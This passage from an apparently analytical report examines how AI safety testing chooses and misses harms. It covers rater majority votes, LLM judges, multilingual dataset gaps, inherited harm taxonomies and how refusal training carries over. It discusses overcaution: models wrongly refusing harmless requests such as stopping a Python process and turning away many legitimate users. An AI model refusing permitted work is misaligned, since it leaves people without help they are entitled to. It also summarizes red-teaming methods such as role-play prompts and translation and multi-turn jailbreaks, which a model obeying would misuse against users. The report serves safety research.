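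Human red teamers, too, could rely more on written instructions when they are inexperienced. More than half of the participants in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, had been red teaming for less than a year. The participants included company staff, contractors and academics, but the researchers found many of them through social media and referrals, so they may not be typical of red teamers.

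Other researchers have recruited people who know a harm from experience. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied prejudice against *jibangdae*, a derogatory Korean term for universities outside the Seoul area. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, they asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to spend 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express the prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. One participant, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. This participant had a chatbot play a parent who politely interviews a tutor and then disparages them to a friend.

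Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say whether outsiders would have done worse. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in success between red teamers who targeted their own race or gender and those who targeted someone else's, but DeepMind had told the red teamers in advance which groups to target. Personal experience may help people think of a harm more than it helps them carry out an attack.

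Recruiting affected people can also hurt them. The Korean participants' distress rose sharply during the task, even though the researchers had screened out applicants who showed signs of trauma. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Asking people recovering from eating disorders to get starvation advice out of a chatbot could be dangerous. Clinicians who treat these disorders may be a better choice, although they will know only the cases that reach them.

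### How a majority vote can erase a harm

Anthropic had three reviewers rate the success of each of the 1,000 sampled attacks, and they often disagreed. Their ratings and the original attacker's had a kappa of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement rose to 0.55 after Ganguli and colleagues left out the attacker and reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. The standard way to settle such disagreements is a majority vote, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026).

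An invented example shows what a majority vote can do. Imagine that 10 percent of a company's raters have had an eating disorder. Of these, 80 percent flag a subtly dangerous meal plan as harmful, but only 10 percent of the other raters do. A random rater then flags the plan 17 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17). For a majority of five, at least three must flag it, and the chance of that is

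10 × 0.17³ × 0.83² + 5 × 0.17⁴ × 0.83 + 0.17⁵ ≈ 0.037

or about 4 percent. The next table compares this with other ways of deciding.

| Who rates the meal plan, and how the company decides | Chance of a "harmful" label |
|---|---|
| One random rater | 17% |
| Majority of five random raters | 4% |
| Majority of eleven random raters | 0.5% |
| At least one flag from five random raters | 61% |
| Majority of five raters who have had an eating disorder | 94% |

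Hiring more random raters makes the problem worse, because a larger panel is more likely to match the general view, which is that the meal plan is fine. Recording a harm whenever a single rater flags it would catch this one more often, but it would also produce many false alarms. If 10 percent of raters wrongly flag a good meal plan, at least one rater in a panel of five will do so 41 percent of the time. Keeping the individual votes would help only if the panel included someone from the affected group, and 59 percent of random panels of five would not. The calculation assumes that raters judge independently and that the affected group is right about the meal plan, and neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

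Real data show a similar loss, though the reasons are less clear. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a large American panel rate the same 350 adversarial chatbot conversations, and kept 104 raters after removing careless ones. Most annotation projects use three to five. In-house safety experts also labeled every conversation. The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34 percent of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30 percent, and the reverse happened on only 4 percent. The experts aren't necessarily right, since they also write the guidelines and may be stricter than the public. But a company that replaced its experts with a majority vote would record far fewer harms.

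Differences between demographic groups account for some disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that most of the groups it examined considered some examples unsafe that the majority had labeled safe. In the STAR project, people from the targeted group judged that the model broke the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the rates were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper also gives combined rates for outsiders of 30 and 39 percent, which are both inconsistent with 41 percent for each rule. These gaps between groups are much smaller than the one in the invented example, although averages can hide sharp disagreement about particular conversations. Members of the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes.

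Balancing the panel by race, gender and age won't solve the whole problem. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that these characteristics only weakly predicted ratings in the DICES data, even though the raters disagreed a great deal. A perfectly balanced panel might include nobody who had ever had an eating disorder. Raters need to know about the harm in question, and that knowledge only sometimes comes with their demographic group. Weidinger and colleagues therefore had medical professionals rate the conversations that tested medical rules.

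The wording of the question also affects which harms are recorded. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, raters scored harm to themselves and harm to other people separately. The gap between the two scores was larger for white raters than for other raters. If a company asks only whether an image is harmful, each rater has to decide whether to count harm to themselves, harm to other people, or both.

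A growing number of researchers want to keep disagreements in the data, according to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation. But with three raters per item, it is hard to tell whether a lone dissenter holds a different view or misread the text, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) concedes about its own data on hateful posts. STAR addressed this by having two annotators each explain their rating. If the ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third annotator read both explanations and gave a verdict, and the project kept all three ratings. This should help to distinguish an insight from a mistake, but only if one of the first two annotators notices the harm. In the meal plan example, two randomly chosen raters would both miss it 69 percent of the time.

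### When a model does the rating

Runs of the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. If a company replaces its five raters with five runs of a model that doesn't recognize dangerous meal plans, all five will probably approve the plan. With human raters, 17 percent of the votes would still have been flags, which somebody looking for disagreement could have found. The model may produce no flags, leaving no sign that anyone could object.

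A model, however, is much easier to correct. Adding one sentence to its instructions about plans that praise a user for eating less and less could affect every conversation it rates afterward, while retraining hundreds of annotators would take much longer. Using a model therefore shifts the decision about which harms are recorded from the annotators to whoever writes the definition of harm.

Red-teaming researchers often don't write their own definition of harm. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 30 percent gave no definition, only five papers developed their own, and 70 percent reused an existing taxonomy. When researchers reuse a taxonomy, their results depend on which harms an earlier team included. Wan and colleagues showed this by running eight automated raters on the same responses from two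 of Meta's models. One rater, OpenAI's moderation tool, has no category for misinformation. It missed 35 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as harmful, and 23 of those 35 were answers to requests for misinformation.

The eight raters all agreed on 89 percent of the 1,040 responses that the human had also labeled. But they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the human had labeled harmful, so the high agreement came mostly from obvious refusals. The choice of rater changed which of the two models looked safer. One person did all the human labeling, and Wan and colleagues point out that this person couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was true. Another annotator might have labeled a somewhat different set of responses harmful.

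Models do rate some harms well. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a model and a human annotator agreed closely on whether responses had complied with unsafe requests, with a kappa of 0.86 across 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. That task was fairly clear-cut. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that models identified overt harm, such as violence, more reliably than problems with financial advice. Diet advice is probably closer to financial advice. If so, automated rating will add to the advantage that easily tested harms already have.

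### Missing translations and missing harms

A test can be missing in a particular language for two reasons. The company may have a test for the harm in English but no version in, say, Hausa, a major West African language. A good translator can fix that. Or the harm may be specific to a place and appear on nobody's list, as with the prejudice against *jibangdae*. Even a flawless Korean translation of every English test would leave that prejudice out.

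In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) separately examined the Hausa, Swahili and French text in 20 public safety datasets. They sorted each language's text into six kinds of harm and checked whether people had originally written it in that language. The table shows the best material they found for each.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
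| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original |
| Harassment | Original | Original | Original |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation | Original |
| Extremism | None | Original, in part | Translation |
| Sexual content | Translation | Adapted translation | Original |
| Misinformation | Translation or machine-written | Original | Translation |

The lack of original self-harm data in Hausa and Swahili is worrying because people often talk about suicide indirectly. A prompt translated from English can keep its literal meaning but contain none of the euphemisms a Swahili speaker would use. Tests that include a harm can therefore still miss the ways people express it.

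Money and the number of speakers don't fully explain the gaps, since Swahili has original data on misinformation and French does not. The Swahili data exists because researchers responded to an election. This looks like local agenda-setting, in which an event that mattered to people in one place produced data about one harm. Other researchers later relabeled the same posts for two more datasets, so someone counting datasets could mistake a single burst of interest for a sustained effort.

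Even when a test for a harm has been translated, the translation may be poor. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that put its Hausa and Swahili material through the same process and scored the translations. The Swahili policy documents scored 93 and the Hausa ones 66, below the project's own minimum of 70, but the project released them anyway. Categories can also translate badly. In a Kenyan dataset, local fact-checkers agreed little (a kappa of 0.13) when they sorted passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that these categories, which the dataset's creators designed for comparing countries, don't match distinctions that Kenyans make. The passages may also have been hard to classify.

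The audit covers only public datasets, and companies may have better ones. One person assessed each dataset's contents in a given language, and the search was not exhaustive. It is also uncertain how the audit's findings relate to model behavior. Onuoha and colleagues report that translating a harmful request into Swahili got an unsafe answer from one 2023 model about 83 percent of the time. By 2026, this method mostly failed, but attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 42 to 71 percent of the time in African languages. They connect the success of these attacks to the shortage of long conversations in the African-language data, but they also note that such attacks work about as well in English, so the shortage can't be the main cause.

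*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes a more general argument about threat models, the sets of harms, attacks and situations that tests cover. It describes a "threat-model coverage gap" between the people a test's designers had in mind and the people who end up using the system. Medicine has had the same problem with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed this difference. Likewise, Gaikwad argues, an automated red teamer can search a fixed list of harms thoroughly without revealing that one is missing.

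Gaikwad tested an open model from Meta with 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 in the other five languages, or about 9 percent. Software translated the requests and rated the responses, and no native speakers checked the results. The statistical test also assumes the 375 prompts are independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so the result is less certain than it looks. More fundamentally, every request came from an English list. The experiment is evidence that safety training carries over imperfectly to other languages, but it can't show that local harms are missing from the list.

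Gaikwad says the argument would be weaker if an automated attacker working from an English-centered taxonomy found local harms as often as local evaluators do. But an attacker doesn't have to work from such a taxonomy. A current model told to name prejudices specific to South Korea could probably identify the one against *jibangdae*. Automated attackers may therefore miss local harms more because companies don't instruct them to look than because they can't find them.

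Companies can also learn about local harms after release, from incident reports. Gaikwad thinks this already helps, since the 9 percent is far below the 79 percent an earlier study found for GPT-4 in 2023. However, the two studies used different models and methods. Incident databases also rely mostly on English-language news, so a Hausa speaker harmed by a chatbot's advice may have to interest a foreign reporter before a safety team hears about it.

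## How category lists become training data, and what happens to harms left out

Many red teamers and annotators work from a list of harms that somebody else wrote. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes how researchers compiled a particularly detailed one. They collected eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, along with 16 policies from nine AI companies on what people may not do with their models. They worried that a language model would make things up, so they read every line themselves, noted each risk named, and grouped similar risks by hand. The resulting taxonomy has 314 narrow categories, which are grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. Allaham and colleagues later expanded it with harms from the news.

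Every company's policies covered harassment, privacy violations and crime. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically mentioned non-consensual nudity. No company mentioned harm to workers, such as undue surveillance. That category is on the list only because of a White House executive order from October 2023. Few policies went into detail about people relying on AI too much. This makes sense, since a usage policy lists what customers must not do, and someone who trusts a chatbot too much isn't breaking a rule. A list compiled from such policies will lean toward deliberate misuse.

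The way a list divides up harms can also affect how much testing each one gets. Privacy and discrimination account for 132 of the 314 categories because the list combines each type of violation with each type of sensitive data or protected group. Eating disorders are a single category. A dataset with the same number of prompts for every category would therefore devote 42 percent of them to privacy and discrimination and 0.3 percent to eating disorders, although nobody had decided that privacy and discrimination deserved 132 times as much testing.

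### From a category to a training example

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the 314 categories into a test. Language models drafted prompts for each category, and human experts edited them, usually two or three times, until each category had five to ten good ones. In the paper's example, a prompt about automated credit decisions starts as a plain request to judge a client's loan application. The edited version casts the model as a bank's assistant and describes a named client who wants $50,000 and has a credit score of 720. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts twice, once in uncommon dialects and once with claims that experts endorsed the request. The finished test has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per category.

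Each category also has its own scoring instructions. GPT-4o wrote most of these and judged the responses. A refusal scores 1, an ambiguous answer scores 0.5, and detailed help scores 0 even if it comes with a warning. Zeng and colleagues ranked 22 models by how often they scored 1, from 15 percent for DBRX Instruct to 89 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet.

A harm can be missed in this process even when it is on the list. AIR 2024 lists eating disorders, but the test's prompts have to make a risky intention clear, and someone in recovery who asks for a meal plan has no such intention. A model could refuse every request for tips on starving and still give people in recovery harmful meal plans.

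Training data needs responses as well as prompts. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried to improve, each prompt comes with a safe response and an unsafe one. The developer adjusts the model to minimize the average, over all these pairs, of

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log(p(unsafe) / p₀(unsafe))])

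Here p is the probability the model gives to a response, p₀ is that probability before training, β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safe response becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. Because the developer minimizes the average loss across all pairs, a category with 2 percent of the pairs starts out with about 2 percent of the influence.

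Some developers instead train a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens prompts or responses. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes one that scores each text on seven categories and labels it safe if no score reaches 0.5. The classifier will therefore miss a harm outside those categories unless the text happens to resemble one of them.

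### Old lists in new datasets

That classifier takes most of its categories from AILuminate, a standard from the industry group MLCommons, because results based on homemade lists can't be compared. *AprielGuard* (2025), another classifier, uses 16 categories from an earlier benchmark called SALAD-Bench, partly because test data for them already existed. Language models generated all of AprielGuard's training data, so new examples can still follow an older list of harms. SALAD-Bench itself merged eight earlier datasets and labeled them partly according to OpenAI's and Meta's policies.

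*Think Before Refusal* (2025) based its safety data on earlier taxonomies. Its seven harm categories include violent crimes, fake news, and suicide and self-harm, but not emotional dependence. Some developers expand the list they borrow. *LLM360 K2* (2025) extended a 2023 taxonomy from 60 specific harms to more than 120 and had six annotators write about 1,200 prompts, roughly ten per harm.

Inherited lists can also leave gaps in automated judges, like the lack of a misinformation category in OpenAI's moderation tool. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measured harmfulness with a version of Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained on the MLCommons categories. That classifier would probably not detect if a model got worse at handling emotional dependence.

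A category can stay on a list after the concern that put it there has faded. AIR 2024 includes OpenAI's usage policies from both 2023 and 2024, so it still has categories for military use and depictions of violence, which the newer policy had dropped. It also covers harm to workers, a category from the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Anyone who builds a dataset from AIR 2024 will still write prompts about that harm, even though addressing it has lost political support. Downs found that government programs persist in the same way.

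Reports of people developing delusions during conversations with ChatGPT came in 2025, so a dataset that copies a 2024 list unchanged will probably leave them out. AIR 2024 describes plans for updates, but these won't change datasets that others have already built. A list's age isn't the only reason harms are left out. WildGuardMix, a dataset from 2024, already had a category for overreliance and mental health crises, according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) says many benchmarks emphasize well-known harms such as hate speech and overlook others, such as deception and leaks of personal information.

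Borrowing another team's ratings is also risky, because the labels may not mean what they appear to mean. Kumar and colleagues combined two popular datasets in which annotators had compared pairs of responses. In one, "chosen" meant only that a response was the safer of the two, and an automated judge rated 82 percent of the chosen responses unsafe. In the other, "rejected" often meant less helpful, and 87 percent of the rejected responses were safe. A developer who trained on either dataset without checking it would teach the model some of the behavior they wanted to remove.

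### Why refusal might carry over to a new harm

Gaps in a list matter less if training on one harm also protects people from others. There is good reason to expect some protection. Before safety training begins, a language model has already learned from its training text that poisons, scams and threats are dangerous. Safety training may only need to teach it to refuse requests that look dangerous, and examples from almost any category could do that.

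*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) offers some support for this. In three models, different kinds of harmful request produced a shared pattern of internal activity and patterns specific to each category. After the researchers removed the shared part, what remained could still cause refusals, though the effect varied between models. This would explain why protection carries over only partly to new harms. A new harm can set off the shared pattern, but the model may never have learned to respond to the specific one.

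In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that matter most for safety. They repeated the search with datasets that each contained a single type of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs or human trafficking, and excluded parameters that also mattered for harmless questions. They measured the overlap between each pair of harms as the number of parameters found for both, divided by the number found for either. With two related search methods, harms with more similar content overlapped more, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. With a third method, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

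The stronger correlations suggest that protection may spread mainly between similar harms, but they cover only five types of harm. The study also measured where safety-related parameters are, not how the models behaved. Protections against two harms could rely on different parameters and still both improve with the same training.

### Experiments that leave a harm out

A more direct test is to train a model without any examples of a harm and see how it handles that harm. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023 that they had first trained only to be helpful. They then trained each version on 1,000 more examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe responses to harmful requests. For some versions, the harmful requests covered a broad mix of harms, and for others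 they covered only harassment or only illegal activity.

A larger model wrote the safe responses by criticizing and revising unsafe ones according to one of four "constitutions", each a page or so of ethical principles. The standard for judging actions is their results in the consequentialist constitution, duties and rules in the deontological one, and good character in the virtue one. The subordinate constitution requires the model to serve goals that humans set.

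Del Pinal and colleagues then tested the harassment-only models on chemical and biological dangers, and the illegal-activity-only models on misinformation. They chose these pairs because the subjects in each were far apart. Two other language models checked 700 candidate prompts for each narrow training set. They found two harassment prompts that touched on chemistry or biology, which the researchers removed, and no illegal-activity prompts that involved misinformation.

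Before safety training, the model gave harmful responses to 97.6 percent of the chemical and biological prompts and 90.7 percent of the misinformation prompts. The table shows the percentages after training. There were 42 chemical and biological prompts and 54 misinformation prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological, after harassment-only training | Chemical and biological, after broad training | Misinformation, after illegal-only training | Misinformation, after broad training |
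|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 31.9 | 13.8 | 24.4 | 5.2 |
| Deontological | 36.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Virtue | 44.3 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Subordinate | 44.3 | 10.5 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

Training on 500 examples about an unrelated harm eliminated more than half of the harmful chemical and biological responses and more than two-thirds of the harmful misinformation responses. Still, in seven of the eight comparisons, the narrowly trained model gave harmful responses at least twice as often as the broadly trained one.

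Del Pinal and colleagues left HarmBench's copyright prompts out of their results because even their broadly trained models, and larger models with full safety training, did badly on them. They suspect that their training prompts had no good examples about copyright, though they say the constitutions could also be a poor fit for it. If they are right about the examples, copyright was a real gap in the training data, and training on other harms did little to make up for it. Excluding copyright makes the protection look more dependable than it was.

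Copyright was also the exception in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. The researchers removed four randomly chosen topics from a classifier's training data and tested whether it could still recognize them as unsafe. Its F1 scores for violence, fraud and disinformation hardly changed, but its score for copyright fell from 87 to 62. A request for the full text of a novel looks harmless unless one considers who owns the text, so it has little in common with threats or scams. The disinformation result is weaker evidence because a closely related misinformation category stayed in the training data.

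In practice, a harm is more likely to have a few training examples than none. Kumar and colleagues used standard DPO to retrain three models whose safety training had been removed. The retrained models gave harmful responses to 29.7 percent of test prompts in categories each making up less than 5 percent of the training data, compared with 16.5 percent in better-covered categories. When the researchers instead presented the examples in stages, from easy to hard, the figures fell to 7.5 and 4.4 percent.

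With the improved method, prompts about neglected harms therefore got harmful responses less often than prompts about well-covered harms had before. They were still about 1.7 times as likely to get a harmful response as prompts about well-covered harms, down only slightly from 1.8. Harder test prompts in the neglected categories may explain some of that gap.

Other experiments suggest that protection depends on the variety of the training requests and the kind of task, as well as the subject. *SafeSwitch* (2025) found that a component trained on one set of harmful requests also helped with another, and that the set with more varied requests gave better results. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), training only on bias raised image-handling models' refusals of directly harmful requests to 79 percent on one test but only 26 percent on another. Models that had learned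 to refuse harmful questions about images still rarely refused harmful requests to locate something in an image, so a model may handle a harm well in one kind of task and badly in another.

Classifiers can also learn new categories from instructions. *SafeVision* (2025) tested image classifiers on eight new categories, including gambling and cults, and gave each a written policy and four examples. SafeVision and general-purpose models did well, while other specialized classifiers did poorly. This helps once somebody has noticed a missing harm, but it can't identify which harms are missing.

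### Harms with nothing to refuse

Most of these experiments used requests that a model should refuse. With emotional dependence or delusion, there may be no such request. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), one type of simulated user plays a person who believes they are in a real relationship with the chatbot. At first, this user says they trust the chatbot more than anyone and would rather keep talking than answer a friend's call. Refusing to talk could hurt a real person in that position, but an affectionate reply could deepen the dependence. A good reply would be kind and encourage the user to call the friend back. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions doesn't obviously teach it to reply this way.

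*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that some models empathized so much that they endorsed dangerous beliefs, some refused to engage with people in crisis, and others treated serious problems as minor. About 55 percent of the harmful responses came early in a crisis, when people hinted at their distress without using obvious keywords. GPT-5 responded harmfully in only 8.5 percent of cases, but these were concentrated in conversations about addiction and eating disorders. In those conversations it treated worrying behavior as ordinary planning, and the harmful meal plans would be an example of this failure.

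Products that have all had safety training can respond very differently. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) tested chatbots with messages from a distressed child who seemed to feel safer talking to an AI than being at home. Microsoft's Copilot said it couldn't be the child's best friend, while another chatbot offered to be an "AI best friend". Only Perplexity suggested a crisis hotline. OpenAI's August 2025 model did much worse on emotional reliance than on self-harm, which may be another sign that protection against some harms doesn't easily extend to others.

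More of the usual safety training may not help. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes between refusing to help with suicide and refusing to engage with someone who is suicidal, and points out that suicide prevention depends on staying connected. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) makes a similar argument about emotional conversations in general. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), further training made models refuse unsafe requests and refer people to support almost every time, but their responses became less relevant to what the person had said. A test that counted only refusals and referrals would have missed this decline.

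OpenAI has tried to give its models more options than refusing or complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares o3, which the company trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which it trained to give the most helpful answer that its safety policy allows. The newer approach should suit sensitive conversations better, but someone still has to recognize emotional dependence as a harm and write a policy for it.

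Safety training might also change how a model behaves in general, as if it had adopted a different character, and this could help even when there is nothing to refuse. Del Pinal and colleagues tested for this by asking their models about 360 statements on ethics and deference to authority. The deontological model, whose safety training consisted of 500 replies about harassment, agreed with 96 percent of the statements about moral duty, up from 63 percent before that training. Its agreement with utilitarian statements fell from 61 to 35 percent. But agreeing with a principle is easier than applying it over months of conversation, and the study didn't test the models on emotional dependence.

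### When training makes a model too cautious

Heavy training on a prominent harm can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble it. XSTest, a common test for this problem, includes questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, the same small classifier wrongly flagged 40 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on one dataset but under 6 percent after training on another. The choice of training data matters, but the datasets differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show that too many examples of a prominent harm caused the false alarms.

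*aiXamine* (2026) argues that models both refuse harmless requests and miss unfamiliar dangers because they have memorized familiar patterns of risk without learning to judge context. As evidence, it reports large differences between related categories. On its tests of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, a model's best and worst categories differed by an average of 47 points. If this explanation is right, training on another thousand examples of a well-known harm could make models refuse more harmless requests without helping much with harms missing from the lists.

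The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced harmful responses while keeping wrongful refusals on XSTest at or near zero. Developers are more likely to miss wrongful refusals if they score models only on harmful prompts, as AIR-Bench does, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal.

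Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can affect many people when the harm is rare. Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot for a low-calorie meal plan, and that the plan would be dangerous for 100 of them because they have an eating disorder. A model that refuses 90 percent of the dangerous requests and 5 percent of the others will turn away 90 people who are at risk and 4,995 who are not, or about 55 wrongful refusals for every justified one. A test made up only of dangerous requests would measure the 90 percent refusal rate, but not the wrongful refusals or whether the 90 people got any help with their eating disorder.

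## Which blind spots public attention predicts

Training against some harms only partly protects people from others, so it matters which harms a company leaves out. A blind spot is a harm that matters but has little or no safety data. Public attention alone predicts blind spots poorly, because a harm can be in the news every day and still be almost impossible to test for. A simple model that combines public attention with ease of testing makes more specific predictions, though some are wrong.

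### A simple allocation model

Suppose that a safety team thinks of harms in proportion to their salience, and that an idea's chance of becoming a usable test equals the harm's testability. A testability of 1 means that every idea works, and 0.05 means that one in twenty does. Each category's share of the finished safety data is then

share of data = (salience × testability) / (total of salience × testability over all categories)

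Whether a harm's share of the data is too small depends on how much the harm matters. Each harm has a reference weight, which is an estimate of its importance, and the weights add up to 1. The coverage ratio is a harm's share of the data divided by its reference weight, so a ratio below 1 means that the harm is under-covered. All the inputs in this example are invented.

| Harm | Salience | Testability | Share of data | Reference weight | Coverage ratio |
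|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | 0.40 | 1 | 61% | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Hate speech | 0.20 | 1 | 31% | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| Emotional dependence | 0.10 | 0.4 | 6% | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Job loss | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Emotional dependence and job loss are both blind spots, but for different reasons. Rearranging the formula shows why:

coverage ratio = (salience / reference weight) × (testability / average testability)

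The average testability, with each harm weighted by its salience, is 0.655. For emotional dependence, the attention factor is 0.33 and the testability factor is 0.61, so lack of attention lowers its coverage more than low testability does. For job loss, the factors are 0.86 and 0.08. It gets nearly as much attention as it deserves, and its coverage is low almost entirely because it is so hard to test for. To reach a coverage ratio of 1, emotional dependence would need about 42 percent of all public attention and job loss about 91 percent, assuming in each case that the other harms divide the rest in the same proportions as before.

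In the allocation model, salience and testability are separate, but publicity can also lead a company to make a harm easier to test. If attention to emotional dependence doubled while attention to the other harms stayed the same, that harm's share of the data would rise from 6 to 12 percent. If the company also doubled the harm's testability by hiring clinicians to write scoring guides, the share would reach 21 percent. OpenAI's work with physicians in 2025 may have had this kind of effect.

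Coverage ratios can't show whether a company tests enough overall, because a company that wrote ten times as many prompts in the same proportions would have the same ratios. And unless every ratio is exactly 1, at least one is below 1.

### Five kinds of harm it would miss

The allocation model predicts a blind spot wherever a harm matters and has low salience, low testability or both. At least five kinds of harm should meet these conditions.

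| Kind of harm | Why the news might miss it | Why a test might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow harms | Nothing sudden happens for a reporter to cover | Each response looks harmless by itself |
| Harms spread thinly over many people | No single victim has a dramatic story | The pattern appears only when someone compares many responses |
| Harms that appear only over long conversations | Usually only the user sees the conversation | One prompt and one response can't show the harm |
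| Harms to people outside the rater pool | The newsrooms that safety staff follow may be far away | Raters don't recognize the harm |
| Harms whose news peak has passed | Reporters have moved on to other subjects | No particular reason |

Testability depends on who judges the harm as well as on the harm itself. In the earlier invented example, the dangerous meal plan would have a testability of 0.04 with five random raters and 0.94 with five raters who have had an eating disorder.

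The prediction about past news peaks needs a qualification because companies keep old data. Suppose a company adds 1,000 prompts a year, and a harm gets 300 of them in the year of a scandal but 20 in each of the next four years. After those five years, the harm has 380 of the 5,000 prompts, or 7.6 percent, which may look adequate. But 79 percent of those 380 prompts date from the scandal year, and newer models have probably learned to pass many of them. The blind spot would be the newer forms of the harm, which a count of prompts by category would not show.

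### What 272 experts consider serious

Testing these predictions requires an estimate of how much each harm matters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, provide the most detailed one available for the MIT taxonomy, which divides seven domains into 24 risks. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

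For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and organizations carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figures were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12 percent when the experts assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

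The five risks with the highest average severity all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. The experts' probabilities of catastrophe vary more, but all were above 5 percent, and the highest is at most about four times the lowest. In the invented example, by contrast, weapons instructions have 27 times as much data as job loss. If a company used the experts' probabilities as reference weights, no risk would be small enough to ignore, and any category with almost no data would be a blind spot.

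The experts may have overestimated the dangers. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Exaggerating every risk equally wouldn't affect the reference weights, which depend only on relative size. But the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the group of raters differed by risk, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. If one group overestimates its risk more than the others do, that risk will get too much weight.

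Overreliance on AI ranked 20th in severity, but eighth when all 272 experts could choose any three risks as their top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain the difference, since the second question had people judging risks outside their own fields. The survey began shortly after the Raine family sued OpenAI, when chatbot dependence was in the news. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale missed part of what worried people. This seems at least as likely, because the scale's ten areas of harm include property damage and privacy but not mental health or relationships.

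The choice between the two rankings could determine whether overreliance counts as a blind spot. In the invented example, lowering the reference weight of emotional dependence from 0.30 to 0.05 would raise its coverage ratio from 0.2 to 1.2, even if nobody wrote a new prompt.

The experts' ratings may also share some weaknesses with news coverage and testing. Saeri and colleagues warn that people can picture the thresholds for security disasters more easily than those for gradual social and economic change. A slow harm could therefore get both few tests and a low reference weight, which would make the lack of tests look reasonable. Harms to people outside the usual rater pool could be under-tested and underrated too. Of the 211 experts whose region the study reports, two came from Africa and three from Latin America.

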